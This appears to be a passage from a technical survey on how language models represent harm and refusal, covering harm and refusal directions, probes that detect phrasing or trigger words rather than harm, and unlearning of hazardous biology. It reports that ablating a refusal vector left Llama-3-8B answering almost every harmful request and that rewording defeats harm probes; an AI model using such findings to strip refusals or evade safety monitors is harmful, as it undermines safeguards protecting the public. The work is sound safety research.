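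The same method can find different directions in the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. On Gemma-3, the two directions were 73 degrees apart. Applied to the tuned model at a 1 percent false-positive rate, the base model's direction caught 17.5 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1 percent for the tuned model's own direction. Using the base direction lowered AUROC only from 0.979 to 0.922. In the other three families, the two directions were 17 to 39 degrees apart and the base direction transferred well. A low cosine between the base and tuned directions, such as the 0.155 on OLMo-3, may therefore mean either that training created a new direction or that it rotated an existing one.

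The angle also affects the evidence that harm and refusal are separate. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between the two, and Reblitz-Richardson found 0.16 on GPT-OSS-20B, but both compared readings at different tokens. Llorente-Saguer got a cosine of about 0.3 without using refusal labels, by changing where the activations for harmful and harmless prompts came from. So a large part of the distance between harm and refusal could come from the reading position.

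Chat models refuse most harmful prompts, however, so the last template token may reflect refusal no matter how the researcher labels the prompts. The 73-degree angle would then be another sign that harm and refusal differ. Llorente-Saguer interprets it this way, but grants that the measurements can't distinguish two features from two views of one feature. Repeating the comparison on the refusal-stripped models, which keep the template, would help test this interpretation.

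Harm directions computed in the same way can agree closely even across languages. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Such models often answer harmful requests in lower-resource languages that they would refuse in English. They translated 100 pairs of matched harmful and harmless prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam and computed a harm direction for each language at the same token. In a middle layer, the English direction had an average cosine of 0.90 with the other five, and those five averaged 0.95 with one another. So the refusal gap between languages doesn't come from a missing harm signal, although the signal was stronger in English. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer,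 with cosines of at most 0.10. Adding the harm direction at each step of the reply still turned 65 percent of harmful answers in the Indian languages into refusals, against about 13 percent for a random direction, and caused refusals on only 4 percent of harmless prompts. A direction can therefore influence a behaviour even when it is almost perpendicular to the activation change that accompanies that behaviour.

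### What changes refusal

If the harm signal and refusal are distinct, something has to connect them. Reblitz-Richardson investigated whether refusal depends on harm alone or on the broader moral content that lets a model judge an action right or wrong. The main experiment used OLMo-3 and 42 pairs of matched requests, such as embezzling an employer's funds and handling them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from the model's run on one request into its run on the other, at the attention heads that feed the last token before the reply, and measured how far this moved the refusal signal and a similar signal for moral judgment.

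Reblitz-Richardson repeated the copying with only the part of the difference between the two requests that lay along the k strongest directions for moral content. The table shows how much of the full effect this partial copy reproduced.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Copying more moral directions kept moving the judgment signal, but the refusal signal stopped changing after three. Copying a single harm direction had given 33 percent for refusal, which was close enough to that plateau to count as equal under the margin the study had set in advance. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and barely on the rest of the moral content. The evidence for this is thin. The 95 percent interval for the gap between judgment and refusal, −0.07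 to 0.39, includes zero. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17 percent of the most clearly ill-intentioned requests, so there was little refusal behaviour to explain. About three quarters of the effect on refusal lay outside the 16 moral directions.

The account holds on two of the four models in the study.

- In OLMo-3, the copying experiment supports it.
- In GPT-OSS-20B the support is only correlational. During the model's reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the remaining moral content.
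- Llama-3.1-8B contradicts it. Copying moral content reproduced 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgment, while harm alone reproduced 59 percent of the effect on refusal.
- Qwen2.5-7B is indeterminate. Refusal responded to more than harm (54 percent against 38), but with 19 pairs the study couldn't tell whether it responded as broadly as judgment did.

Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent, while removing random directions left it at about 75 percent. Removing OLMo-3's refusal direction lowered its accuracy by two points. Refusal and moral judgment therefore share some structure in Llama.

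Steering results are also mixed. Reblitz-Richardson's harm direction flipped 33 percent of replies on Qwen2.5-14B, but its effect on Llama-3.1-8B did not hold up. In *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), strengthening a recognition direction led Llama 3.1 to refuse in only 9.5 percent of the cases where it interpreted an ambiguous prompt as harmful, compared with 93 to 94 percent for Mistral and Qwen2.5. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction, however, had made Llama 3 refuse nearly all harmless prompts. Whether a stronger harm signal produces a refusal seems to depend on the model and on how the researcher extracted the direction.

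### Attention, MLP layers and the start of the answer

Each layer of a model adds to the residual stream twice, first through attention and then through a component called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's activations separately. Weng and colleagues measured these additions one by one in their 18 pairs of models. For the harm signal, they trained a probe on each addition and computed its AUROC. For refusal, they used a score based on the words the model was about to produce:

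$$\text{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

R is a set of tokens typical of refusals, and C is a set typical of compliance. The score z_t(h) is what token t would get if the model predicted its next token directly from the activations h. A component's refusal writing is RES after the component's output is added minus RES before. For example, if refusal and compliance tokens are equally likely before an MLP, and refusal tokens are 20 times as likely after it, the MLP's refusal writing is log 20, or about 3.0. Since a component might push every prompt towards refusal, Weng and colleagues subtracted the average refusal writing for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.

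Harm was easier to read from attention than from the MLPs in all 36 models, with the widest gap in the early layers. Adding the attention output also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream, but adding the MLP output didn't. In contrast, the MLPs wrote more of the refusal signal than attention did in all 18 instruction-tuned models, mostly in late layers.

Post-training changed the refusal writing far more than the harm signal. Net refusal writing rose in all 18 pairs for the MLPs and in 12 for attention. The first row of the table divides the writing that pushed against refusal by the writing that pushed towards it. The second row compares writing towards refusal words with writing towards 16 sets of matched control words, so 1 means no preference for refusal.

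| Measure | MLP, base | MLP, tuned | Attention, base | Attention, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing against refusal ÷ writing towards it | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Refusal words ÷ control words | 1.10 | 4.20 | 0.77 | 1.63 |

The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23 percent of the MLPs' positive refusal writing in base models and 64 percent in tuned ones. The chat template could explain part of this difference, because the researchers used one only for the tuned models. When they reran six pairs of models on identical inputs, the tuned models' MLPs still wrote more refusal, though the layers where they did so varied.

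Weng and colleagues tested whether attention and the MLPs are causally linked by inserting the attention outputs from a harmful prompt into the model's run on a matched harmless one. They then repeated this while resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values. Each test used 100 prompt pairs, without reasoning.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, unchanged | With attention from harmful prompts | With later MLPs also reset |
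|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three of the four models, inserting attention outputs increased the number of refusals, and resetting a chosen set of later MLPs cancelled most of the increase. As a matched control in those three models, resetting attention in the same layers removed much less of the shift in the refusal score. The MLPs responsible seem less precisely located than the summary "attention sees, MLP refuses" suggests. In Gemma4-12B, resetting a random set of later MLPs removed 74 percent of the shift, compared with 82 percent for the chosen set. The account doesn't fit Qwen3.5-9B, where inserting attention outputs didn't change the number of refusals.

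Zhao and colleagues found low harm scores for prompts that a model wrongly refuses. But in the three models that Weng and colleagues examined closely, the harm signal at attention was stronger for wrongly refused XSTest prompts than for those the models answered, though weaker than for plainly harmful requests. At least some over-refusal may therefore start with the harm signal rather than with an oversensitive refusal mechanism.

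Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Weng and colleagues tracked the harm and refusal signals at six points in the output of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Probes could read the harm signal throughout, though they did worse in the middle of the reasoning and recovered as the answer began. The MLPs contributed little to the refusal signal a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning. At the start of the answer, their contribution jumped to a median of 16.76, summed over all layers. With reasoning switched off, the MLP contribution at the same point was 13.94, compared with −1.47 for attention.

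RES can't show that these models decide to refuse only when the answer starts. It counts words that open a refusal, such as an apology, and a model is unlikely to produce these in the middle of its reasoning, even if the reasoning already leads towards refusing. Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on GPT-OSS-20B suggest that the reasoning affects whether the model refuses. Changing the argument in the reasoning made the model refuse all seven harmless requests tested and answer six of ten requests it had refused (five of ten in a repeat). These samples are very small and come from one model. Kompella and Mahajan found that refusal in Sarvam-30B builds up as the model writes. Adding the harm direction during a single prediction raised the score of refusal words for only a couple of layers and had no effect at the output, whereas adding it at every step produced refusals.

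The causal evidence from Weng and colleagues is also weakest when the models reason. With reasoning on, inserting attention outputs from harmful prompts at the start of the answer raised the number of refused harmless prompts from 7 to 9 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 9 in Gemma4-12B, but lowered it from 23 to 21 in Qwen3.5-9B. By then the written reasoning is part of the input, and changing a few attention outputs may not be enough to outweigh it.

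## Probes that detect trigger words instead of harm

All the harm detectors described so far learned from examples, so they will use whatever most easily separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, such as the full stops in AdvBench. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is much wider, and that probes for harmful requests mostly learn how the requests are phrased and which words they contain.

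### From near-perfect scores to failure

Wang and colleagues studied seven chat models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine on the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

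They first tested the probes on prompts from the same datasets used for training, pairing one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset and holding back a fifth of the prompts for testing. Accuracy was above 98 percent for every model and pairing, consistent with earlier work.

They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on datasets not used in training. Dolly is another set of ordinary instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of prompts the probes classified correctly for three of the seven models.

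| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
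| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so a score of 0.4 percent means the probe classified almost every AdvBench request as harmless. It may have learned to tell questions from commands instead of harmful requests from harmless ones. The name ForbiddenQuestions suggests that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions. If Alpaca's harmless prompts were mostly commands, such a probe would classify AdvBench's commands as harmless too.

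A badly placed threshold could also lower these scores even if the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. That seems to happen in other studies. Llorente-Saguer's direction, fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca, still had an average AUROC of 0.96 when the harmful prompts came from HarmBench. But the threshold can't explain everything here, because the Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4 percent of the harmless Dolly prompts and only 0.4 percent of the harmful AdvBench ones.

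Next, Wang and colleagues asked whether the activations were needed at all. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which sees only the text and counts words and short word sequences. It scores a prompt x as

$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_{w} n_w(x)\,\log\frac{P(w\mid \text{harmful})}{P(w\mid \text{harmless})}$$

where n_w(x) is the number of times the word or sequence w occurs in the prompt. A word ten times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones adds log 10, or about 2.3, each time it appears. This classifier knows nothing about meaning, yet its accuracy on familiar data was between 84 and 100 percent, and mostly above 95. Probes on the first layer's activations, which have had little chance to combine words into a meaning, were also 94 to 98 percent accurate.

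The comparison shows that the familiar test sets are too easy to distinguish a probe that detects harm from one that counts words, but it doesn't show that the probes count words. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For instance, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the rewritten prompts as harmless.

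Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of the rewrites as harmless. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the rewrites, and the probes classified most of the paraphrases as harmless. The table gives accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

| Model | Dataset | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites, paraphrased |
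|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Wang and colleagues identify two patterns that probes learn from these results. Their paraphrasing experiment is evidence for *instructional patterns*, the structure and phrasing typical of prompts in harmful datasets. Their evidence for *trigger words*, vocabulary that people associate with malicious requests, is that the probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, such as the one about killing a Python process.

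Two other kinds of probe, logistic regression and a small neural network, also scored 99 percent on the original prompts and 23 to 30 percent on the rewrites. Probes on base models did about as badly on unfamiliar data as probes on instruction-tuned ones. This matters for the finding that base models already carry a harm signal, because a probe that had learned phrasing would also work equally well before and after refusal training.

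However, Wang and colleagues don't report results for harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way. If the probes classified those as harmless too, they would have learned little besides phrasing, but if they still flagged them, they would have learned something about harm as well. Some rewrites may also read oddly, since the instructions to GPT-4o asked for words that sounded like the originals and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money".

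Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes fail to use this understanding. When they asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the answers were right 96.5 to 100 percent of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They didn't ask about the harmless rewrites, however, so a model that relied on phrasing, as the probes did, could have done just as well.

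*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop in several models, where removing the most predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the probes usually ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones, so removing the words seems to have reversed the signal as well as weakened it.

### Vocabulary, topic and style

A confound is any difference between the harmful and harmless training prompts other than harm itself. Wang and colleagues name two, but three matter here. The clearest way to tell them apart is to test the probe on pairs of harmless prompts that differ in only one respect. A probe that detects harm should give both prompts in a pair about the same score.

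| Confound | Prompt | Matched prompt | What a consistent gap in scores would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | How do I kill a frozen program? | How do I close a frozen program? | The probe responds to alarming words |
| Topic | How does a flu virus get into a cell? | How does water get into a root? | The probe responds to virology |
| Style | Write a guide to baking bread. | What's the best way to bake bread? | The probe responds to commands |

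Wang and colleagues' rewrites changed the vocabulary and topic but kept the style, and the probes still flagged them. Their main test is therefore evidence about style, and their XSTest result is evidence about vocabulary. Neither experiment tests topic. Style is an especially easy shortcut when each dataset has only one label, as AdvBench and HarmBench do, because a classifier can succeed by recognising the source of a prompt (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026).

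Topic matters most for the influenza question. General collections of harmful prompts cover many subjects, such as theft, fraud and harassment, so a probe couldn't do well by detecting any single one. Requests for hazardous biology are all about biology, unlike most harmless prompts in a general dataset. A probe trained to tell these two groups apart could score almost perfectly by detecting virology, and it would then flag vaccine researchers as readily as attackers. Using small talk as the baseline in the invented model led to the same mistake.

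Such a probe would also spoil any test of whether a model represents harm and domain knowledge separately. If the probe responds to virology terms, a researcher who finds that "harm" overlaps with virology has compared virology with itself. Paraphrasing the requests doesn't help because it keeps the subject, and changing the subject usually removes the harm as well, as it did when "bomb" was replaced with "bread". The only remedy is to compare harmful and harmless requests about the same subject.

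### What the replies rule out

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones that use the same alarming words. The harmless question about killing a Python process, for example, has a harmful counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on both sets in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each test used a type of harmless prompt and its harmful counterpart, both left out of the probe's training data. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier and 0.68 for one based on single-word counts.

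These probes therefore detect something that can't be inferred from the words alone. Wang and colleagues' probes failed on XSTest after training on datasets in which phrasing predicted the label, whereas Tsatsos's training prompts had similar phrasing in both classes. This suggests that what a probe learns depends more on its training data than on any lack of information in the activations. The design removes most of the vocabulary confound and much of the style confound. Topic remains a confound, since one prompt is about software and the other about a person. None of XSTest's ten kinds of harmless prompt is devoted to a science.

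The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank when Tsatsos tested the same kind of probe on OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The probes' AUROCs were 0.75, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.84 for the four models, against 0.64 for the text classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had the smallest gap, the two confidence intervals overlap. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts, 29 to 42 percent of the harmless ones that sounded harmful, and at most 3 percent of ordinary Alpaca instructions. So they partly detect how dangerous a request sounds. Thresholds set to catch 90 percent of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

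Llorente-Saguer's high AUROCs against XSTest and Zhao and colleagues' low harm scores for wrongly refused prompts are also evidence against simple word-spotting. Topic, or the difference between questions and commands, could still explain either result.

In the reply-inversion test, steering with Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's judgment while the prompt stayed the same, so the prompt's vocabulary, topic and style cannot explain the change. These confounds can still enter through the prompts that defined the direction. If a model associates virology with danger, a direction that mostly represents virology might also make it answer that a prompt could cause harm. A useful control would build a direction from harmless virology questions minus harmless questions on other subjects, and check whether adding it has the same effect.

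### Matched prompts inside one science

Together these results suggest what a probe must do to count as reading harm:

- It ranks a harmful request above a harmless one with nearly the same vocabulary, topic and style. Asking how to get into a neighbour's locked car and asking how to get into one's own would be such a pair.
- It beats a text-only classifier trained on the same prompts.
- It still does so on prompts from a source it never saw in training, preferably without a new threshold.
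- If the claim is about hazardous biology, both prompts in each pair are about biology.

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have repeated Wang and colleagues' test with matched pairs within a single scientific domain. In the closest study, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect conversations about biological and chemical weapons. Their probes read the whole exchange, including the model's reply, so they may detect a dangerous answer as well as a dangerous request.

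He et al. thought existing probes raised false alarms because a few alarming tokens could decide the score. Their probe averages its score over 16-token stretches and then takes the mean of the eight highest-scoring stretches, so an isolated word counts for less. They reported a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, on a logarithmic scale. Random guessing scores about 2 percent on this measure, and a perfect detector scores 100 percent. The table gives their probe's results against harmless conversations from inside and outside the relevant science.

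| Model | Biology attacks against ordinary chat | Harmful against harmless biology conversations | Chemistry attacks against chat on other subjects | Chemistry attacks against harmless chemistry chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0 | 68.3 | 87.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1 | 66.9 | 86.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.2 | 74.0 | 89.1 | 76.8 |

The two chemistry columns use the same attacks, and the harmless prompts in both come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The main difference is therefore the subject of the harmless chat, and changing it lowers the probe's score by 12 to 20 points. This is fairly direct evidence that part of the score comes from recognising chemistry. The probe also seems to detect something besides topic, since a pure chemistry detector would do far worse in the last column. The biology columns are harder to compare because the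 harmful conversations differ as well.

Writing style could account for some of what remains, because the attacks came from people trying to defeat a safety system, who may not write like ordinary users. The Llama probe scored 99.9 on exam questions in chemistry, biology and physics, which look nothing like an attack.

He and colleagues also built 448 harmless prompts around 64 alarming biological terms, placing them in crossword clues, typo corrections and similar settings. Every probe did worse on these prompts, as did a language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier. Most of the probes also misclassified questions about how to progress in *Plague Inc.*, a game in which players spread a disease. These tests control for alarming biological vocabulary, but they don't control for virology as a subject, because prompts such as crossword clues aren't virology questions.

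Their chemistry training data came closer to a matched design. For each combination of a safety rule, a type of user and a situation, a model wrote one harmful request and one legitimate question on a related topic. The test data didn't keep this pairing, so the scores can't show whether the probe would distinguish the harmful request from the legitimate question in a pair.

Other researchers have built parts of the missing test. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, but it measures models' responses, not their activations. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) sorts biology prompts into benign, dual-use and hazard-adjacent tiers. All of its public prompts are suitable for a university lecture, so they provide hard harmless examples for a biology probe but no harmful requests for comparison.

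## Unlearning hazardous biology that overlaps with ordinary biology

Unlearning methods, like probes, can fail to distinguish harmful content from its general topic. The error is worse in unlearning because it can remove the model's knowledge of virology, for example, whereas a probe would only flag harmless virology text as dangerous.

### How representation misdirection works

Li and colleagues lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score with a method they called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It dates from 2024, and later studies still use it as a standard of comparison. RMU starts with two copies of the model and freezes one of them. The researchers draw a random vector u of length 1 and keep it for the whole run. They pass hazardous text through the other copy and penalise the distance between its activations at a chosen layer and the vector c·u, where the number c sets how large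 the new activations should be:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u \right\|^2\right]$$

M_updated(t) stands for the activations of the copy in training at token t, and T is the number of tokens in the text. The researchers also pass ordinary text through both copies and penalise any difference between them:

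$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \right\|^2\right]$$

Training minimises the sum L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets how strongly to protect ordinary text. It changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. Afterwards, hazardous text produces unusually large activations that point roughly the same way whatever the text is about. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers have difficulty processing activations this large.

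The table gives scores before and after RMU for three models (25 percent is guessing).

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Li and colleagues tried three older methods on Zephyr-7B, and none came close to this result. The best of them left a biology score of 43.8 and lowered the MMLU score by seven points. They also held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Scores on these were similar to scores on the public questions both before and after unlearning, so the effect extended to the more sensitive material.

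The small loss on MMLU is weak evidence about virology, because MMLU covers 57 subjects. A fall of 30 points in one of them lowers the average by about half a point if the subjects count equally. The model lost its introductory virology because of RMU's loss function, in which neither term refers to harm. The training data contrast biology papers with encyclopaedia text, and these differ mostly in topic, much like harmful biology and small talk in the invented model. Training can therefore satisfy both terms by disrupting whatever the model represents about biology.

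Li and colleagues built a retain set from harmless biology, the obvious remedy, but found that RMU worked better with encyclopaedia text. In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice matters on Zephyr-7B by running three methods with each kind of retain set: RMU, a variant that adapts c during training (Adaptive RMU), and their own method, SRMU. The unmodified model scored 64.7 on WMDP biology and 58.5 on MMLU.

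| Method | WMDP biology, general retain text | MMLU | WMDP biology, same-domain retain text | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.8 | 56.9 | 48.5 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 25.3 | 55.0 | 49.3 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 28.5 | 57.1 | 38.3 | 52.5 |

When the retain text came from the same domain as the forget text, RMU removed less than half as much hazardous knowledge as before and did more damage elsewhere. Even moderate overlap was enough to cause this, since the biology forget and retain sets shared only about a fifth of their single words. The two terms of the loss probably pull the same activations in opposite directions.

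SRMU tries to avoid this by scoring each entry of the activations before training. The score is log(1 + f/r), where f is the entry's average on forget text and r its average on retain text. An entry averaging 3 on both gets log 2, or 0.69, while one averaging 2 on forget text and 0.5 on retain text gets log 5, or 1.61. SRMU then sets larger target activations for the high-scoring entries. This recovered about half of the forgetting that had been lost, which suggests that contrasting hazardous and harmless text within one domain helps. MMLU still fell by six points, and Chen and colleagues report only the overall MMLU score, so it's unclear how much ordinary virology knowledge the model kept.

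### Models trained with less overlap

These results suggest that entanglement makes unlearning harder, but changing the retain set also changes the training data. In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues reported an experiment that kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with different degrees of overlap between biology and everything else.

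To set the overlap, the researchers used Selective Gradient Masking. In each layer, they reserved the parameters of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. Training on a biology article changed only the reserved parameters. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched those parameters off, so the model had to learn to predict that text without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network in the usual way.

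Wybitul and colleagues trained the six models with this technique for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of steps. They used the masking only to produce models with different amounts of entanglement, and did not delete the reserved parameters afterwards or identify them to the unlearning methods.

To check that it had worked, they took the final-layer activations for 1,024 examples from each pair of domains, averaged them over each text and measured the distance between the two groups. By all three measures they used, biology moved further from the other articles as masking increased, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 percent. As a control, they compared unrelated articles with those on neighbouring subjects (medicine, chemistry and earth science). The masking had treated these two groups alike, and they also separated, but three to four times less.

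They then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted Gradient Ascent raises the model's prediction error on biology text, concentrating on the words it predicts most confidently, while training it to predict other text well.
- Weight Divergence Regularization trains on the other text while pushing all the weights away from their starting values. Its loss contains no biology text at all.
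- RMU pushes activations on biology text towards a random vector, as described above.

The researchers compared the models after each had forgotten the same amount, measured as a rise of 0.4 in prediction loss on biology. In natural logarithms, that rise cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by about a third. At that point, the most disentangled models had lost about 4 times less performance on retained text than the most entangled model under both Weighted Gradient Ascent and RMU, and about 1.3 times less under Weight Divergence Regularization.

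The Weighted Gradient Ascent result is the clearest, because the models fell into the same two clusters as in the measures of separation. The standard errors for Weight Divergence Regularization overlapped. RMU barely hurt performance on retained text in any model, so its factor of 4 is a ratio of two very small numbers, and the model with 20 percent masking did as well as the most disentangled ones.

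For virology, the neighbouring subjects matter more because none of the methods trained on them, which left them unprotected. Weighted Gradient Ascent again reduced performance on these subjects about 4 times less in the disentangled models. With RMU, Wybitul and colleagues found no clear ordering. They think the differences may have been too small to measure.

This is good evidence that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage, but the masking also concentrated biology in a few parameters, which alone might make knowledge easier to remove. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they altered the training procedure and possibly other properties of the models. The study also separated biology from the rest of Wikipedia. For influenza questions, the difficulty is separating hazardous virology from harmless virology, and a developer would need labels for both before training could separate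 them.

### Unlearning along a refusal direction

RMU's target vector is random, but it can be replaced with one that represents a concept. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond forgetting* for several concepts, including truthfulness, sentiment and refusal. For refusal, they trained a linear probe to distinguish AdvBench's harmful requests from Alpaca's harmless ones and used its weights as the vector λ. They call λ a refusal vector, but comparing harmful with harmless requests doesn't separate refusal from harmfulness.

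If h holds the original model's activations on a piece of forget text, the two versions of their method train the model towards these targets:

$$\text{addition: } h + c\,\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{removal: } h - c\,\langle h, \lambda\rangle\,\lambda$$

The term ⟨h, λ⟩ measures how far h extends along λ, so the removal version subtracts that component. The forget text came from WMDP's biology and cybersecurity collections, and the retain text was general. The table gives the percentage of requests refused and the WMDP score, averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

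| Treatment | Requests tested | Llama-3-8B refused | Llama-3-8B WMDP | Zephyr-7B refused | Zephyr-7B WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harmless | 3.8 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 54.4 |
| Add random vector | Harmless | 4.8 | 34.0 | 9.6 | 26.0 |
| Add refusal vector | Harmless | 100.0 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 26.7 |
| None | Harmful | 98.1 | 58.7 | 90.3 | 54.4 |
| Remove random vector | Harmful | 98.1 | 57.5 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
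| Remove refusal vector | Harmful | 1.9 | 38.4 | 49.0 | 36.8 |

Adding either vector lowered the WMDP score by about the same amount, but only the refusal vector made the models refuse many more harmless requests. The loss of knowledge therefore came from displacing the activations, while the change in refusal depended on the direction. Removing the refusal vector also lowered the WMDP score, but refusal of harmful requests collapsed. Across these treatments, the WMDP score fell while refusal rose, stayed flat or collapsed, which is strong evidence that knowledge and refusal can change separately. Llama-3-8B after removal is the worst combination for a developer, because it answered almost every harmful request and still scored well above guessing on WMDP.

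The last row is weak evidence that the harmful-against-harmless direction holds hazardous knowledge. Removing a random vector did almost nothing because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given activation. The vector for truthfulness is a better comparison. It has no particular connection to weapons, yet removing it from Zephyr-7B lowered the WMDP score to 32.9, further than removing the refusal vector did. General damage may also explain part of the fall, since removing the refusal vector from Llama-3-8B lowered its MMLU score by almost nine points.

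Steering experiments give another reason to doubt that a concept vector shows where a model stores knowledge. When Dang and colleagues added or removed the truthfulness vector while the model ran, without changing its weights, WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed level or fell together. The selective loss of WMDP performance appeared only after training on the forget text. They acknowledge that their methods may mask knowledge rather than erase it, so WMDP scores might rise again with further training.

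### Protecting matched questions, or targeting single facts

None of these methods pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject, which is the contrast that isolates harm in the invented model. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) builds its method around such pairs. They come from ConceptGuard, a benchmark that matches each of 2,595 hazardous questions with a benign one from the same field.

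The method collects the activations h that enter a layer as the model reads the benign questions, and computes the average of h·hᵀ, a matrix that records which directions those activations use. It keeps the smallest set of directions that accounts for 95 percent of their total squared length. If the columns of V are these directions, the projector

$$P = I - VV^{\top}$$

deletes them from any activation. Ronchetti then trained a change to the weights, ΔW, that made the model worse at predicting text about hacking, but applied it only after the projector, as ΔW·P. For any benign activation that lies in the protected directions, P·h is zero and the change has no effect. In the final quarter of the layers, where Ronchetti made the changes, the protected directions took up an average of only 8 percent of the space. That left plenty of room for the change.

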